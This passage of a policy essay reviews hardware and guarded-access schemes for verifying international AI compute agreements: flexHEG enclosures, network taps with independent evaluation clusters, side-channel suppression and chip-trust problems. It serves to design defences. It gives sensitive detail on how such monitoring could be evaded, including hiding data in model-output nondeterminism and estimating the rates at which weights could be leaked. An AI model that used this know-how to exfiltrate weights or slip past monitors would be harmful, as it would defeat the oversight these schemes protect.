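One early prototype monitors an accelerator by measuring its power use in fine detail. It tests only the monitoring, so it doesn't show whether an enclosure can keep an attacker out.

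TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post, jonathan h wrote that its product "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips", which would rule out probing and circuit editing, but a recruitment post isn't evidence that the product works. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) lists such enclosures among the proposed solutions, but cites the company's website and no test report.

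Another experiment tested whether small explosive charges could destroy a GPU so thoroughly that nobody could recover its keys. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) describes eight trials on an older NVIDIA accelerator. Four destroyed the chip, one only knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The researchers call the method reliable and ready for immediate use, but eight trials with eight different set-ups can't establish that. They hadn't yet combined the charge with a sensor, and they acknowledge that owners would need permits and trained staff.

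False alarms would be expensive for any mechanism that destroys the chip. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every hundred years, a cluster of 100,000 separately enclosed GPUs would lose about 1,000 healthy ones a year, worth $30 million at the H100's price. A mechanism used only for verification can erase the keys instead of destroying the chip.

Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk by the researcher who developed the original concept, divides the problem into six components:

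- a physical perimeter with sensors and masking noise
- a mechanism that disables the device
- a processor that applies the rules
- a way to receive authenticated updates
- encrypted links between devices
- a method for checking properties of a whole cluster

He thinks all this is feasible but says some parts are unsolved. He is confident that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs, citing an American military research programme that ran from 2013 to 2017. He is less sure that they can secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks, which matter most when the owner is the suspect.

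### Heat, repairs and lead time

A security module that stores keys produces little heat, but a Blackwell GPU can give off 1,200 watts. The enclosure has to release that heat without leaving an opening for tools. If the protective layer sits between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is inside too, the heat still has to cross the enclosure wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings in the wall with metal foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat through the wall to a second loop outside. They report no tests of either design on a working accelerator.

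Repairs are an even bigger problem. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted about once every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, how often an enclosure needs repairs depends heavily on how many GPUs it holds.

| GPUs in one enclosure | Average time between interruptions | GPUs exposed by one successful break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 years | 1 |
| 8 | about 9 months | 8 |
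| 72 (a Blackwell or Rubin rack) | 29 days | 72 |

A sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have about 50 interruptions over four years. Many would need only a restart, but some would need new parts. The builder could install spare GPUs and leave the broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would be simpler in NVIDIA's racks, which connect GPUs through central switches, than in Google's grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routing. Without spares, someone would have to open the enclosure to make the repair, then reseal it and give the device new keys. Both states would have to trust that person or watch the work.

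Lead time may rule out flexHEG hardware for an agreement reached soon. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The protected chips would therefore displace the others 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began, or between autumn 2030 and late 2034 if it began in January 2027. Petrie and Aarne had argued that flexHEGs should be ready for large-scale use by 2027.

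Adding parts to existing servers would be faster. A server exchanges data with the rest of the cluster through its network card, which a third party could replace with one containing a guarantee processor. This could also work for countries that can't buy the newest NVIDIA chips. But an added card would be easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator than a circuit in the chip itself, so the card would also need a retrofitted enclosure.

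### Removing unobserved access

Cankaya thinks researchers should mostly stop trying to make a processor that two rival states can both trust. In his design, each side trusts only its own computers, and the two sides check each other's results. It works like this:

1. The states draw a boundary around a group of AI servers. All traffic across it passes through *network taps*, devices that copy data from a fibre-optic cable.
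2. The taps send the verifier only hashes of the traffic. The prover keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
4. The prover enters that data into a sealed-off evaluation area inside its own facility. This contains at least three small clusters: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party.
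5. Each cluster repeats the computation and checks that it gives the recorded output and that the agreement allows it.
6. If the three agree, a short verdict leaves the area. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

Both sides still have to trust the parts that connect these machines, but those parts contain no computing circuits. An optical splitter, for example, can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The prover uses a splitter to see everything the verifier's taps send out, so the taps can't secretly transmit the prover's data.

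A stolen attestation key would be useless against this system, because the system doesn't accept any accelerator's signature as proof. To cheat, the prover would have to get data past the taps or make computers from three different supply chains produce the same wrong answer.

To stop the prover from bypassing or altering the taps, monitors would continuously watch the cabling, the outer perimeter, who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Inspectors would examine other parts at random. Cankaya considers seals and physically unclonable functions useful extra layers, but he doubts they will fully protect unguarded hardware from a highly capable state in the near future, if ever.

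Everything in the design has to fit existing chips. He wants installation to take weeks or months and cost less than 10 per cent of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent. Storage seems to meet that cost target. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover could keep a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 GPUs on about €22.5 million of hard drives, even with very wasteful data formats.

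*Zero-knowledge proofs* could eventually replace the evaluation area. They convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI and recommends an enclosure with a guarantee processor instead. Cankaya agrees that the proofs aren't ready, but keeps them as a second plan.

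His paper is a working draft, which he published partly to attract corrections. Cankaya and colleagues' more detailed design for a gateway that checks a data centre's traffic also needs testing. Their simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They cite existing network equipment that runs at such speeds, but nobody has put all the parts together.

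### Closing the other routes out

Taps are useless if the prover can move data around them. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines whether hidden equipment could send data by radio, sound, vibration, power cables or cooling water. Its goal is to limit leakage rather than eliminate it, since a few kilobits a second would be nearly useless for training a model across sites, and copying out a model with 70 billion parameters at 5 kilobits a second would take more than three years.

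The calculation uses a standard result from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem. A channel with bandwidth B, signal strength S and noise N can carry at most

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits a second. Shielding reduces S and a jammer increases N. To limit a very wide channel of one gigahertz to one kilobit a second, the defender has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing high-security enclosures weaken radio signals far more than that, but AI racks need large openings for air, water and cables. MIRI therefore combines a cheaper metal enclosure with jammers, filters, sensors and inspections.

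MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight Blackwell racks worth $32 million, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' value. For 100,000 GPUs, the parts would cost $6 million to $26 million. The estimate comes from a three-week research project without a prototype, and MIRI had difficulty pricing the power filters, which may be the most expensive item.

It also leaves out people and inspections. A hundred guards and inspectors at $200,000 each would add $20 million a year. Destructively inspecting ten racks would cost up to $40 million each time, more than all the other parts together. Inspecting ten racks would have a 65 per cent chance of finding hidden equipment if the prover had put it in one rack in ten, but only a 10 per cent chance if it was in one rack in a hundred, assuming the inspectors recognised it whenever they saw it. MIRI isn't sure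 whether such inspections favour the inspector or the cheater.

A more serious leak could pass through the taps. Small rounding differences can change the words a language model chooses, so repeating a computation doesn't always give exactly the same output. A prover could hide data in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate about 0.1 bits for each *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. For eight racks with 576 GPUs in total, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this gives 115 kilobits a second, more than 20 times the leakage rate in MIRI's example. The prover could then leak the 70-billion-parameter model in eight weeks. This worst case assumes that the prover controls every answer and the GPUs are always busy. Software that makes each computation exactly repeatable would remove most of the problem, and DeepSeek published some in 2026, but the verifier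 would have to require its use.

### Proving a chip free of hidden flaws

Cankaya's main objection to purpose-built chips is that nobody can prove that a complex chip contains no hidden flaw. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. This is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

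The precedent is nuclear arms control, where an inspector may want to confirm that a container holds a real warhead while the owner wants to keep the warhead's design secret. An electronic instrument could measure the object and display only "yes" or "no", but the owner would have to trust that it didn't leak the measurements, and the inspector that it hadn't been rigged to display "yes". Cankaya writes that researchers have worked on such systems for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. According to a review he quotes, there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics.

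The flexHEG design partly addresses this objection because it doesn't require trust in the accelerator. Only the guarantee processor has to be free of hidden flaws, and it could be much smaller and have a public design. Petrie and Aarne suggest that inspectors compare scans of randomly chosen chips with that design. They also suggest putting three processors from different manufacturers in each device and accepting any answer that two of them give. Cankaya's own proposal uses redundant computers in a similar way.

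But the guarantee processor would not be extremely simple. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell GPU. Even 1/192 of an H100's speed is about 5 trillion operations a second. The nuclear precedent gives little reason to expect that two rivals would accept a chip that complex soon. A simpler chip that only counted and signed would be easier for them to accept but could check fewer rules.

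Cankaya's evaluation area also needs powerful chips, and he doesn't claim to prove them flawless. Each side can use a small, simple computer to give instructions to a fast, untrusted one. The fast computer isn't told which answer the prover claimed, so it can't simply return that answer. This is a good defence if the computers have different weaknesses, which the two sides would have to establish by testing.

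### Whether a state would accept the guards

Petrie and colleagues object that intrusive verification could expose national secrets and help a rival catch up, which would worsen an AI race. They also think finding a neutral inspector that every major power trusts would be extremely hard, and they propose the flexHEG as an electronic substitute for one.

Cankaya tries to reduce the intrusion. The verifier receives hashes and short verdicts, the prover's data does not leave its building even in encrypted form, and the prover can watch every signal that leaves the verifier's equipment. But the inspectors would still learn about the layout and staff of a rival's most valuable data centres. The evaluation area is particularly sensitive because verifier-controlled computers would handle model weights there, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. A state that used the same data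 centres for military work might refuse for that reason alone.

States have accepted similar arrangements before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They monitored what left the gates without seeing most of what happened inside. Inspectors at an AI facility would have to monitor more than the gates, since data can leave through a cable or as a signal through a wall.

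FlexHEGs would also be intrusive. Every party would have to monitor the factories that made the guarantee processors and enclosures. The tamper-evident version, which Petrie and Aarne consider sufficient for verification, works only if someone visits to inspect the enclosures. They suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring, and note that in the extreme case the enclosure could be the whole data centre. FlexHEGs would then be nearly the same as guarded access.

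The owner would also have to accept a processor that has access to all its data. Dalrymple's first requirement is that the owner can trust the device never to spy on it, even after later updates, and his devices could work with a connection that only lets data in. If the devices also enforced rules, an outside authority could stop certain computations, perhaps with updates every ten minutes. A government might find that harder to accept than foreign guards at the gate.

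Guarding looks more practical for an agreement in the next few years, because it works with existing chips and doesn't require a breakthrough in tamper resistance. It may still fail politically, in which case better enclosures would help by reducing the number of guards and visits needed.

### What commercial TEEs can still do

Both sides would keep commercial TEEs. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for protecting AI models, uses hardware security as one layer among several. It calls for accelerators that protect a model even under physical attack, as well as controlled entrances, shielded racks and buildings that meet government rules for secret work. The standard doesn't rely on the chip alone, even though the company that owns the hardware is the defender.

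A TEE could be more useful under guard than it is today. Guards from both states could provide the physical protection that AMD and Intel leave to the data centre. The TEE would then stop the prover's staff from changing the monitoring program through software, as it was designed to. But the prover might have extracted a key before the guards arrived, so the verifier would want new keys created under observation. Software attacks such as Mior would also still work until the maker fixed the flaw they exploit.

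TEEs also suit parties with little motive to cheat. Petrie and Aarne think the limited security of TEEs may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to attack its own chips. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were already developing TEE-based records of how a model was trained. Allied governments that mainly wanted a reliable record of each other's training runs could use the same tools, as long as none of them expected to gain much from a false record.

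Petrie and Aarne see TEE-based software as an interim measure between rivals until more trustworthy hardware exists. They would add tamper-evident seals, independent sensors and intelligence agencies looking for attempts to cheat. The software could be deployed quickly because the chips are already in the data centres. But they estimate that the replacement hardware is 3.7 to 7.9 years away, so the interim could last longer than the five-year pause in Plan A.
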